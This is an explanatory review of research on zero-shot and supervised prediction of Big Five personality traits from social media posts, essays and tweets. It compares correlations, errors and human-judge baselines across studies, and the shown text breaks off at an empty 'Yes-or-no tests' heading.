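# Predicting Personality from Everyday Text with General-Purpose Language Models

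## The task, the measures and the yardsticks

Personality prediction from text means estimating a person's psychological traits from what they have written or said. Psychologists were counting words for this purpose in the 1990s, and by the early 2010s computer scientists were fitting statistical models to thousands of social media accounts. A newer method needs much less preparation. Researchers give a person's posts, diary entries, interview answers or chatbot requests to a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and ask it for trait scores without training it for the task. They then compare its scores with those from a questionnaire the person filled in.

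The studies report agreement ranging from almost none to correlations above 0.6. How good such a result is depends on the questionnaire, how the text was produced, and how well older methods and other people do at the same task.

### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Personality psychology has many systems of traits, but the vast majority of the studies that Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021) gathered for *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* used the Big Five. This system describes a person by their position on five broad dimensions, and most people fall somewhere in the middle on most of them. The sample items below come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire statements.

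| Trait | A high scorer tends to be | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | intellectually curious, ready to try new things | "Have a vivid imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | self-disciplined, dutiful | "Am always prepared" |
| Extraversion | strongly engaged with the outside world | "Make friends easily" |
| Agreeableness | considerate, kind, generous | "Have a good word for everyone" |
| Neuroticism | prone to anger, anxiety and low mood | "Often feel blue" |

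Some authors score neuroticism from the opposite end and call it emotional stability.

The respondent marks how well each statement fits, usually from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, and for these the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. The trait score is then the average. Suppose someone answers 5 to "Make friends easily", 4 to "Am the life of the party", 3 to "Have little to say" and 2 to "Keep in the background". The last two describe the opposite of extraversion and become 3 and 4, so the extraversion score is 4.0. This is the self-report score, the usual standard for checking predictions.

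Questionnaires differ greatly in length. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items. Its successor, the BFI-2, has 60, twelve for each trait, while the BFI-10 has only two for each. Much of the data in this field comes from myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests between 2007 and 2012. Its users could choose IPIP versions of 20 to 100 items (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014, *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*), and a few hundred also took a 336-item version that covers 30 narrower traits.

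A longer test is usually more reliable, meaning that its results are more consistent across its items or when the same person takes it again. A test is valid if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. No questionnaire is perfectly reliable or valid, and errors in its scores lower their correlation with the predictions, so even perfect judgments of personality would not fully match the questionnaire.

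### From uncontrolled to elicited text

A judge of personality, human or machine, can only work with what the text contains. The psychologist David Funder proposed in 1995 that an accurate judgement takes four steps, which Connelly and Ones (2010) set out in *An Other Perspective on Personality*. The person has to do something relevant to the trait, the judge has to be able to observe it, and the judge then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A better language model can improve only the last two steps. If someone tweets only football scores, there may be very little evidence of conscientiousness to find.

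Studies differ first in how they got their text. At one end of the range is uncontrolled text, which people wrote for reasons unrelated to personality assessment. Examples include Facebook status updates, tweets, and requests to a chatbot for a recipe or computer code. Status updates go out to the writer's whole network and are often about the writer, so they are more revealing than requests for code.

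Everything else is elicited text, which people produce because a researcher or a chatbot asks for it. Some requests are very open. For one widely used collection of essays, psychology students spent twenty minutes writing down whatever passed through their minds. Diaries and recordings of spoken thoughts made for a study are similarly open, since the researcher sets the occasion and the participant chooses the subject. Interview questions direct people more, towards their lives, their work or their relationships. A 2016 experiment by Kwantes and colleagues, described by Moreno and colleagues, was more specific still. Participants read five scenarios, each meant to bring out one of the five traits, and wrote what they would do and how they would feel.

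At the far end, a chatbot asks people directly about themselves, and the transcript may then contain something very close to questionnaire answers. If a participant has typed "I can't stand parties", a low extraversion score shows that the model can turn a plain statement into a number. That is useful, but much easier than inferring extraversion from a week of recipe requests, so the two results should not count as evidence for the same ability. The interview is also separate from the scoring, since researchers can score the transcript with or without a specially trained model.

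### Zero-shot prompting and supervised models

In zero-shot prompting, the researcher gives the model an instruction and a text, with no labelled examples and no further training. The instruction can be very short. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) asked the model to rate Facebook posts on the Big Five, bearing in mind how personality may show in what people post online, and to reply with only a number from 1 to 5 for each trait. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) told the model to act as a social psychologist and score each trait from −0.5 to +0.5. The scores varied slightly between runs even with the model's randomness set to zero, so they averaged four runs.

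"Zero-shot" means that the model was given no examples of people's texts paired with their personality scores to learn from. Its original training text very probably did include a great deal of writing about personality, perhaps even the questionnaires.

Developers of a supervised model collect texts from many people who have also taken a personality test, and fit the model so that its output comes as close as possible to the known scores. The model can be a simple regression on word counts or a large language model. A large language model that researchers have fine-tuned on labelled texts (continued its training on them) counts as supervised, even if the same system without fine-tuning appears elsewhere as a zero-shot model.

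Supervised models usually have two advantages over zero-shot models. Researchers tend to test them on people from the same source as the training data, which therefore already reflects that population's slang, favourite subjects and way of using the platform. Supervised models also learn the general level of the scores. If an app's average user rates their own agreeableness at 3.6, a supervised model learns to centre its predictions there. A zero-shot model has no access to that average, so it may rate everyone too high or too low while still getting the differences between people roughly right, which counts as failure on some measures but not on others.

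### Correlation, error and accuracy

The most common measure is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. It is high when people who score above average on the questionnaire also get above-average predictions, and 0 when there is no linear relation. The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and questionnaire scores, in points on the scale.

The table shows how much the two can differ. It gives the self-reported extraversion of five invented people and three sets of predictions. Model B's predictions are model A's plus one point each, and the flat guess is 3 for everyone.

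| | Self-report | Model A | Model B | Flat guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chloe | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Dev | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Elif | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Correlation | | 0.80 | 0.80 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The correlation for model A depends on how far each person's scores lie from the average, which is 3.0 for both the self-reports and the predictions. The distances are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for the self-reports, and −0.5, −1, 0, 1 and 0.5 for the predictions. Multiplying the two distances for each person and adding up the products gives 2.0. Dividing that by 2.5, the largest sum possible with this much spread, gives a correlation (r) of 0.80. Model B adds a point to every prediction, which also raises their average by a point, so the distances and r stay the same. The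 error, however, rises from 0.4 to 1.0. By that measure model B is worse than the flat guess, even though the flat guess gives everyone the same score.

The same thing happens with real data. Piastra and Catellani report a numerical accuracy score, which is 1 minus the root mean square error (similar to the mean absolute error, but with more weight on large misses). For openness in a set of tweets, ChatGPT scored 0.76, even though the correlation was −0.04. The self-reports in that sample had a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale one unit wide, so a program that ignored the tweets and gave everyone the sample average would have scored about 0.85. A low error can simply mean that most people have similar scores and the predictions were close to that range.

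Correlation is the better measure for a researcher comparing people, but the error also matters when telling an individual "your score is 4.2".

Many computer science studies report neither measure and give an accuracy instead. They divide people into "high" and "low" groups on each trait and count how often the model picks the right group. If the groups are the same size, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. But if 70% of a sample is labelled "high", a program that always outputs "high" is 70% accurate. The split also loses information, because somebody just above the line counts the same as somebody at the top of the scale. Psychologists use "accuracy" more loosely, for any agreement between a judgement and a standard.

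A correlation of 0.3 is hard to picture, but it has a translation. Choose two people at random and ask which of them is more extraverted. If the questionnaire scores and the predictions are jointly normal (each follows the bell curve, and the relation between them is linear), the chance that the predictions put the two in the same order as the questionnaire is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning is short. Subtract the second person's questionnaire score from the first's, and do the same with the predictions. The two differences are again normal, centre on zero and have the same correlation r. The order is right whenever they have the same sign, and the formula is the probability of that.

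| Correlation | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.11 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.44 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 70% |

Under the same assumption, the formula also gives the high/low accuracy when both sets of scores are split at their midpoints, so a reported accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.30 can represent about the same performance. That is modest for judging one person, but a correlation of 0.3 can be quite useful in a study of thousands, where individual mistakes partly cancel out.

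### What earlier models achieved

Older research used programs such as LIWC, which counts how often a text uses words from fixed categories, such as pronouns or positive emotions. In 1999, Pennebaker and King used this kind of count to show that people high in neuroticism write "I", "me" and "my" more often. The links were dependable but weak. Larger datasets later let researchers use an open-vocabulary approach, which identifies predictive words from the data instead of a fixed list. In a 2013 study of some 75,000 Facebook users, Schwartz and colleagues found that predictions from word categories correlated with self-reports at 0.21 to 0.29, depending on the trait, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for open-vocabulary predictions.

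Park and colleagues built the model that later authors most often cite as the supervised benchmark. They used 71,556 myPersonality users who had each written at least 1,000 words of status updates (about 4,100 on average), setting aside 4,824 for testing and training on the rest. They extracted the single words, emoticons, punctuation and short phrases that at least 1% of users had used, then recorded how often each user wrote each item and whether the user had written it at all. They also added 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to occur in the same messages. One topic contained "human", "spiritual", "compassion" and "universe".

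That came to 51,060 features for each person. For each trait, the team discarded the features with little or no relation to it and compressed the rest to 5,106. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training sample.

For the people set aside for testing, the predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.43 for openness, 0.42 for extraversion, 0.37 for conscientiousness, and 0.35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. The mean was 0.38, enough to identify which of two people scored higher on a trait about 62 times in 100. The mean was 0.41 among users who had taken the 100-item questionnaire and 0.34 among those who had taken the 20-item one, so a fair part of the apparent differences between models may be due to differences between questionnaires. The predictions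 also distinguished the traits less clearly than the questionnaires did. The average correlation between different traits, ignoring sign, was 0.29 in the predictions and 0.19 in the questionnaires.

Averages over many studies are somewhat lower. Moreno and colleagues pooled 23 studies of written language, all from before the zero-shot work, and found average correlations of 0.30 for openness, 0.27 for conscientiousness and extraversion, and 0.26 for agreeableness and neuroticism. The spread matters more than these averages. For openness alone, correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.78, and sampling error explained almost none of the variation. Some of the variation was related to method. Four studies that the team classed as using a trained prediction model averaged between 0.42 and 0.58, depending on the trait, while the others averaged between 0.21 and 0.25. But four studies are too few to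 support a firm conclusion, and conference papers also reported clearly higher correlations than journal papers.

People leave other traces online besides text. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled predictions from social media data of all kinds, including posts and pictures, and found averages ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Predictions improved when researchers combined several kinds of trace or added demographic information. A newer and larger analysis, *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024), pooled 534 results from 42 studies of computer prediction and gave an overall estimate of 0.30.

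*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reported a correlation of 0.56, well above all of these, for models that worked from Facebook Likes in a sample of 86,220 volunteers. The models were supervised, and a Like is a click on a page for a band, a brand or a cause. The figure is therefore not a benchmark for text, let alone for zero-shot prompting, though people often cite it as proof of what computers can read from what we write.

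### How well people judge each other

The same paper compared its models with human judges. The participants' Facebook friends, who filled in a personality questionnaire about them, reached 0.49. Other figures for friends differ widely. Park and colleagues found only 0.32 among 745 users of myPersonality, which they attributed to the friends' questionnaire having just two items per trait. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* (Zola, Condon and Revelle, 2021) found agreement of 0.63 to 0.72 for every trait except openness. Its participants had opted in to the exercise, which may have favoured people with close and willing informants.

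The broadest evidence comes from Connelly and Ones, who combined 263 samples totaling 44,178 people. The table shows how one other person's rating correlated with the self-report on four of the traits.

| Who did the rating | Extraversion | Openness | Emotional stability | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Friends | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Work colleagues | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
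| Strangers | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

These are raw correlations, which are the right ones to compare with most results for language models. Connelly and Ones also report correlations corrected for unstable ratings, which make human judges look more accurate. For friends' ratings of extraversion, the correction raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.51. Across all kinds of rater, the corrected correlations for conscientiousness and extraversion are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.51.

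Colleagues may see a person every working day, yet they did not judge several traits much better than strangers did. The authors conclude that closeness matters more than frequent contact, especially for traits such as emotional stability that consist largely of private feelings. They also found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. The self-report is therefore a convenient but imperfect standard, and a prediction that differs from it may still be right about the person.

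Comparing a model's 0.3 with these numbers does not show that it is as good as a friend, because the two have different information. A friend can draw on years of shared experience, while the model may have had two hundred short posts. A stranger who has read the same text is a closer human comparison, but the evidence on such strangers is sparse. Connelly and Ones found only three or four samples, with about 240 people in all, in which strangers had nothing but text or electronic messages to go on, and could pool only how far two such strangers agreed with each other. The correlation between two readers was 0.23 for extraversion and 0.09 for emotional stability, compared with 0.50 and 0.32 for strangers who had watched the person behave naturally.

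## Predicting personality from social media posts

Much of the research on uncontrolled text uses social media posts, because people write many of them and some have agreed to share them along with their questionnaire scores. *Systematic evaluation of GPT-3 for zero-shot personality estimation* (2023), by Ganesan, Lal and colleagues, was an early zero-shot test of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The team gave GPT-3 posts by myPersonality users who had each written at least 20, and asked it whether each user was high or low on a trait.

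They also tried adding a textbook description of the trait, a list of words associated with it, or questionnaire items to the prompt. The F1 scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.56, according to the summary in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's "high" labels that were correct with the share of real high scorers that it found. Random guessing on two equal groups scores about 0.5, so even the best result was only slightly above chance. Questionnaire items helped most, and in some cases GPT-3 with these items did better than a regression model from Park and colleagues, though in the other cases the regression did better.

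Performance fell when the team asked for three levels of a trait instead of two. Three levels require the model to judge how strong a trait is as well as which way the person leans. GPT-3 also tended to give flattering answers, often predicting high openness and low neuroticism.

The name myPersonality now refers to two very different datasets. The original contained profiles, Likes and status updates that users of the app had donated to research. It stopped being generally available around 2018 because of privacy concerns, at the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the political use of Facebook data. Only a subset of 10,000 posts by 250 people remains public, according to Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026). A recent paper on "myPersonality" may therefore have a sample of thousands of people or only these 250.

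### A thousand Facebook users

Peters and Matz had the original data and asked for scores instead of classes. They randomly sampled 1,000 adults who had completed the 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. The average age was 24, and 63% were women. The researchers took each person's 200 most recent updates, which averaged 17 words each. This gave them about 3,400 words per person, somewhat fewer than Park and colleagues had for their supervised model.

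This was too much text for the models to accept at once, so the researchers joined the updates into ten chunks of 20. Each model scored the chunks separately, and the researchers averaged the ten scores for each person. They ran this procedure three times and averaged the results, so each final score combines 30 answers. The three rounds agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, except for GPT-4's openness ratings, at 0.73.

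The table compares the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the supervised model of Park and colleagues.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all five traits, though none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

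Peters and Matz call this accuracy "similar" to that of supervised models in their abstract, but "slightly lower" in their discussion, where they compare an average of 0.29 for the two GPT models with 0.37 for Park and colleagues (whose own figures average 0.38). The fairest comparison is probably less favourable than either description. All 1,000 users had taken the 100-item questionnaire, and the supervised model reached 0.41 among Park's test users who had taken that version. GPT-4's 0.31 is about a quarter lower. In practice, though, this means GPT-4 would put two people in the right order 60 times in 100, compared with 63 for the supervised model. The supervised model also required training data from nearly 67,000 people with known scores, while GPT-4 required none.

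More updates improved accuracy, but the gains shrank quickly. A single chunk of 20 updates, about 340 words, gave a substantial part of the final accuracy. Most correlations were close to their maximum well before 200 updates, with conscientiousness levelling off earliest.

The average scores were less accurate than the correlations might suggest. Both models rated the users as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the users rated themselves. GPT-3.5 also underestimated openness and extraversion, while GPT-4 overestimated extraversion. Peters and Matz suggest that one reason for the openness error is that people who seek out a personality test on Facebook may be unusually curious, and the model had no way to account for that. The size of the errors also varied with the users' gender and, for GPT-3.5, with their age.

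For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.30 on average, and with GPT-4's scores at 0.28. Peters and Matz conclude that the model is on a par with human observers, but the evidence is weak. With 68 people, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.30 runs from about 0.07 to 0.50. The questionnaire also had only two items per trait, the same brevity that Park and colleagues blamed for their own low figure for friends.

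For conscientiousness, the models' ratings agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' self-ratings. Perhaps posts give outsiders a shared impression of how organised or careless the writer is, whether or not it is correct.

Most of these updates contain no explicit statement about the writer's character, so the correlations are good evidence that ordinary posts carry some information about traits and that a general-purpose model can use it without labelled examples. They do not show what that information is, since the model could produce the same correlations by reacting to swearing, mentions of parties or the mood of the posts. Peters and Matz did make it less likely that the models were mostly guessing the writer's sex or age and applying a stereotype. In that case, the correlations should have dropped when the researchers standardised the scores within each gender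 or age group, but they did not change significantly.

The results also may not apply to people who rarely post or would never have installed the app, because everyone in the sample chose to take a long personality test, agreed to share their profile and had posted at least 200 times.

### Newer posts and newer models

The myPersonality posts date from 2007 to 2012, and Peters and Matz expected language models to do even better on more recent writing, which is closer to what the models learned from. But the next large Facebook study, *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025), found lower correlations in posts from 2016 to 2018, even though it used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are both newer than GPT-4. The posts came from 1,214 Italian users, three quarters of them women and most under 26.

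The researchers' prompt described high and low scorers on each trait, then listed a year of a person's Facebook activity in chronological order, with the date, the text, a description of anything shared and the number of Likes. The model rated each trait from 1 to 7. The researchers ran every prompt ten times and averaged the ratings. They did this separately for the year before the questionnaire and the year before that.

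The table shows their best overall results, which combine both models and both years. The last column is the correlation between the two models' scores.

| Trait | Correlation with self-report | Corrected for questionnaire error | Agreement between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
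| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The second column gives correlations corrected for the questionnaire's unreliability. The paper's abstract reports these figures without marking them as corrected. The participants had taken the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has two items per trait and low internal consistency. For openness, its reliability in this sample was 0.42. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, so 0.20 becomes 0.20/√0.42, or 0.31. This is an estimate of what the correlation would have been if the questionnaire had contained no random error, so it is not comparable with the uncorrected 0.31 that Peters and Matz report for GPT-4.

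The short questionnaire explains part of the difference between the studies but probably not all of it, since even the corrected values average only 0.25. The Italian users had also posted less, about 94 entries over two years compared with 200 updates. Marengo and colleagues also controlled for sex and age, and the posts were in a different language. With so many differences, it is impossible to say how much the newer posts or the newer models mattered.

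Gemini gave almost the same answer each time a prompt was repeated. For agreeableness, the reliability of a single run was 0.98, yet its scores correlated with the self-reports at only 0.13. GPT-4o varied more from run to run and was, if anything, slightly closer to the self-reports on average. The two models' scores also agreed with each other far more than with the self-reports. The models evidently found the same things in the posts, but much of what they found had little to do with how people answered the questionnaire. Repeating a prompt removes random variation in a model's answers, but not errors that the model makes every time or that both models share.

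When the researchers averaged the two models' scores, those from one year of posts correlated with those from the next at 0.44 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Older and newer posts predicted questionnaire scores about equally well, with a mean correlation of about 0.15 for each. This is consistent with the models detecting something fairly lasting, although people had also posted more in the earlier year.

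As in the earlier study, the models underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overestimated extraversion. Their average error for conscientiousness was 2.01 points on the seven-point scale, only slightly better than the 2.05 for random numbers between 1 and 7. For openness, the error was 0.98, compared with 1.90 for random numbers. But guessing the same near-average score for everyone would be a much harder baseline to beat than random numbers.

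### Predictions with and without the posts

The 2026 study by Di Cursi and colleagues set a harder test by comparing each model's predictions with those it made without any posts to read. The researchers used 125 people from the part of the myPersonality dataset that is still public, each with at least 25 posts. The typical person had written about 870 words. The model answered the 60 items of the BFI-2 as if it were that person, and the researchers converted its answers into trait scores in the usual way. In the control condition, it got the same items but no text. The researchers tested GPT-4 and three much smaller models that anyone can download (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral).

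They asked the items one at a time or all in a single prompt. The table gives some of the mean absolute errors, in points on a five-point scale.

| Trait and model | Prompting | With posts | Without posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, GPT-4 | one item at a time | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Openness, Gemma | one item at a time | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Agreeableness, GPT-4 | one item at a time | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Agreeableness, Llama | all items at once | 0.68 | 1.33 |
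| Extraversion, Mistral | all items at once | 0.88 | 1.32 |

Gemma had one of the lowest errors for openness, but its error was slightly lower without the posts. Posts reduced error most where a model's default answers were poor. They halved Llama's error for agreeableness, but only to about the level expected from drawing scores at random from a large, mostly American internet sample (0.75).

Average errors can be misleading because they hide how the error varies with people's actual scores. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 points, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rated nearly everyone as open would produce much the same pattern.

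Part of the problem came from filling in the questionnaire rather than reading the posts. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models each person's actual Big Five scores instead of posts. GPT-4 could mostly turn these scores into suitable answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. The smaller models often gave answers that were too close to average for people with very high or low scores. Asking a model to imitate a respondent may therefore understate what it can infer from the text.

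A more serious gap in the evidence is that Di Cursi and colleagues chose not to report correlations, because the narrow range of scores can make them look low even when errors are small. Without correlations, the study cannot show how well the models ranked people. Peters and Matz measured that ranking, so the study does not overturn their results.

The same applies to the finding that more text did not reliably reduce the error. The researchers tested this by giving GPT-4 increasing amounts of text from the six people with the longest texts. Some errors fell, some rose and others stayed flat. Results for six people can easily vary like this even if accuracy improves on average, as it did across 1,000 people in the earlier study. The models were also dated when the paper appeared in November 2026. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the researchers expect that newer commercial models may do better.

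### Reddit comments

Reddit offers much more text, but worse personality scores. The main dataset, PANDORA, has about 17 million comments and labels for the Big Five and two other personality systems, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026). Tables in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), a thesis on the dataset, show that only about 1,600 of its 10,255 users have Big Five scores. These come from results of various tests that users mentioned in their comments, rather than from a questionnaire given by researchers. Some users reported scores, others percentiles, and others only descriptions in words. A score of 60 out of 100 is not equivalent to the 60th percentile, so the data used to judge predictions are inconsistent.

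In their 2025 study, Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four small models for yes-or-no judgements on 14,221 texts from PANDORA. Half of these texts had 25 words or fewer. The researchers asked whether the trait was present in the text, which is not quite the same as asking whether the author has it. A very sociable person can write 25 words about a graphics card without showing any extraversion.

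The researchers counted only clearly high scorers as having a trait, which left the groups very unequal. For conscientiousness, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 82% of the time. They therefore required an F1 of at least 0.5 for both the "yes" and the "no" group, a deliberately lenient threshold. They tested 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and dataset, using PANDORA, what remains of the myPersonality Facebook data, and a set of student essays. Only 13 combinations met the threshold, most of them involving openness or agreeableness in the Facebook posts or the essays.

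They also tested adding trait descriptions and adjectives to the prompt, the kind of knowledge that had helped GPT-3. This almost eliminated unusable answers in most cases, but it made the small models more likely to label a trait as present, which occasionally cancelled out a tendency to label it as absent. The best-balanced result came from Mistral judging agreeableness in Facebook posts with the longer prompt, where F1 was about 0.6 for both groups.

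*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) directly compares zero-shot prompting with supervised models on PANDORA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team computed embeddings for 935,102 posts, averaging 90 words, and trained a small neural network to predict the author's trait scores from them. They set aside a tenth of the posts for testing and had GPT-4o rate these posts without task-specific training.

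The mean squared error was 765.6 for GPT-4o and 526.9 for the best supervised model, which used embeddings from OpenAI. Their square roots give typical misses of about 28 and 23 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper describes this as 45% lower error for the embeddings, but the reduction is 31%; GPT-4o's error was 45% higher. For neuroticism the gap was small (625 against 560), and GPT-4o beat a network that used embeddings from RoBERTa, an older open model.

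There are several reasons not to attribute this result to the lack of training data. GPT-4o had to rate people from 1 to 5, while the known scores ran from 0 to 100. Squared error heavily penalises ratings that are too high or too low overall, even if they rank people well. The prompt also described the text as someone's responses to five questions, when it was a single Reddit post.

The supervised model may have had an unfair advantage too. The posts came from only 1,568 users, who averaged nearly 600 posts each. Maharjan and colleagues treated every post as an independent sample and don't describe any step to keep each user's posts together in either the training set or the test set. If the same users appeared in both, the network could have learned to recognise them. For example, someone who constantly writes about one video game would be easy to match with their score from the training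 data.

Another result in the paper makes this more likely. When the team divided the posts into "high" and "low" halves on each trait, the trained network ranked a random post from the high half above a random one from the low half at least 82 times in 100. If scores follow the bell curve, the correlation of 0.38 that Park and colleagues reached with thousands of words per person corresponds to only about 67 times in 100. It would be surprising if a single 90-word post revealed so much more about its author. Park and colleagues tested their model on people who were not in its training data, so the Facebook figures are a better guide to how much accuracy zero-shot prompting loses by having no training examples.

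## Tests on shared datasets of essays and tweets

Few research teams can get thousands of Facebook profiles, so many test their methods on small public datasets. Researchers often use two of these, one of essays by psychology students and one of tweets from a 2015 competition. Using the same texts makes results easier to compare, but both datasets are old enough that they may be in the language models' training data.

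### Who wrote the texts

The essays go back to Pennebaker and King, whose 1999 study of word use included self-reported traits for more than 1,200 students. Later researchers use a larger dataset of 2,467 essays from 1997 to 2004. The students wrote freely for twenty minutes and typically produced about 730 words.

The questionnaire changed over the years, so the dataset's labels compare each student with others from the same year. Students above that year's average on a trait get a "yes" and the rest get a "no", which makes the two groups nearly equal in size. A model cannot infer that average from a single essay, so Piastra and Catellani used the raw questionnaire results, which they could convert to a common scale for 2,347 students.

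The essays are only partly uncontrolled text. *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people's personality* (Popa, Cola and colleagues) treats them as uncontrolled because the students did not write them for a personality assessment, but the students did write them at a professor's request. One essay, quoted in *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2023), opens with the writer's relief at "finally doing this assignment". According to ChatGPT's explanation of its ratings, the same student mentions feeling shy and wanting to please their parents. People rarely write this much about themselves in a tweet.

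Word choices that signal personality in such essays may not do so elsewhere. *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic* (Mehl, Robbins and Holleran, 2012) compared stream-of-consciousness essays by 90 people with recorded snippets of their daily conversations. The links between traits and word choice differed greatly between the essays and the conversations.

The tweets, which are fully uncontrolled text, come from PAN 2015, a competition to predict the age, gender and personality of Twitter users. Rangel, Celli and colleagues (2015) explain in *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015* that the users took an online personality test, the BFI-10, and gave permission for the use of their tweets. The organisers rescaled the test scores to run from −0.5 to +0.5. The English part of the dataset covers 294 people, half of them women and about four fifths under 35. Most contributed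 exactly 100 tweets.

The task was hard even for supervised models. The 22 teams trained their systems on 152 of the English-speaking users and tested them on the other 142. The lowest average error (root mean square) was 0.144. Guessing the average score for everyone would give an error of about 0.17, and twelve teams did worse. One team predicted the agreeableness of all 32 Dutch test users with no error. That probably indicates a flaw in the data, since people's own answers to a test with only two items per trait are not that consistent.

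### ChatGPT's scores and its confidence in them

Piastra and Catellani tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they call ChatGPT 4, on both datasets. They compared a basic prompt with versions that added the BFI-44 items, the BFI-10 items, 100 trait adjectives, common descriptive words, or six narrower facets of each trait. Only the facets made a noticeable difference, and it was small. The table shows the correlations with self-reports.

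| Trait | Essays, basic prompt | Essays, with facets | Tweets, basic prompt | Tweets, with facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The best correlations for the essays across all the prompts were between 0.25 and 0.29. That is about the average that Moreno and colleagues found for older methods, and ChatGPT reached it without any labelled examples. Results for the tweets were much more uneven. With 294 people, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.1 in either direction, so the apparent benefit of the facets for agreeableness may not be real. The short questionnaire probably also lowered the correlations for the tweets.

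ChatGPT was much worse at estimating the level of a trait. On the essays, it gave an average neuroticism score of 0.375, compared with −0.011 in the self-reports, on a scale one unit wide. This difference accounts for about four fifths of its squared error for the trait. Yet it ranked the students on neuroticism as well as on any other trait. Perhaps people who write down whatever is on their minds tend to write about their worries, and ChatGPT did not adjust for that. For every trait in both datasets, giving everyone the average self-report score would have produced a smaller error than ChatGPT's estimates did.

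The researchers also asked ChatGPT to rate its confidence in each score from 0 to 1. Such ratings would be very useful if they showed when a text contained too little information about its author. But for the tweets, ChatGPT's average confidence was about 0.8 for both openness and extraversion, where the correlations were −0.03 and 0.10. For the essays, it was most confident about neuroticism (0.82), the trait with the largest error.

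ChatGPT's confidence ratings mostly rose with the scores it gave. When the researchers kept only the more confident estimates, numerical accuracy got slightly worse. As they gave it fewer of each person's tweets, the correlations fell towards zero for every trait. The confidence ratings fell much less and stayed fairly high, so a user who relied on them would have had no warning that the scores had become almost meaningless.

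### Yes-or-no tests

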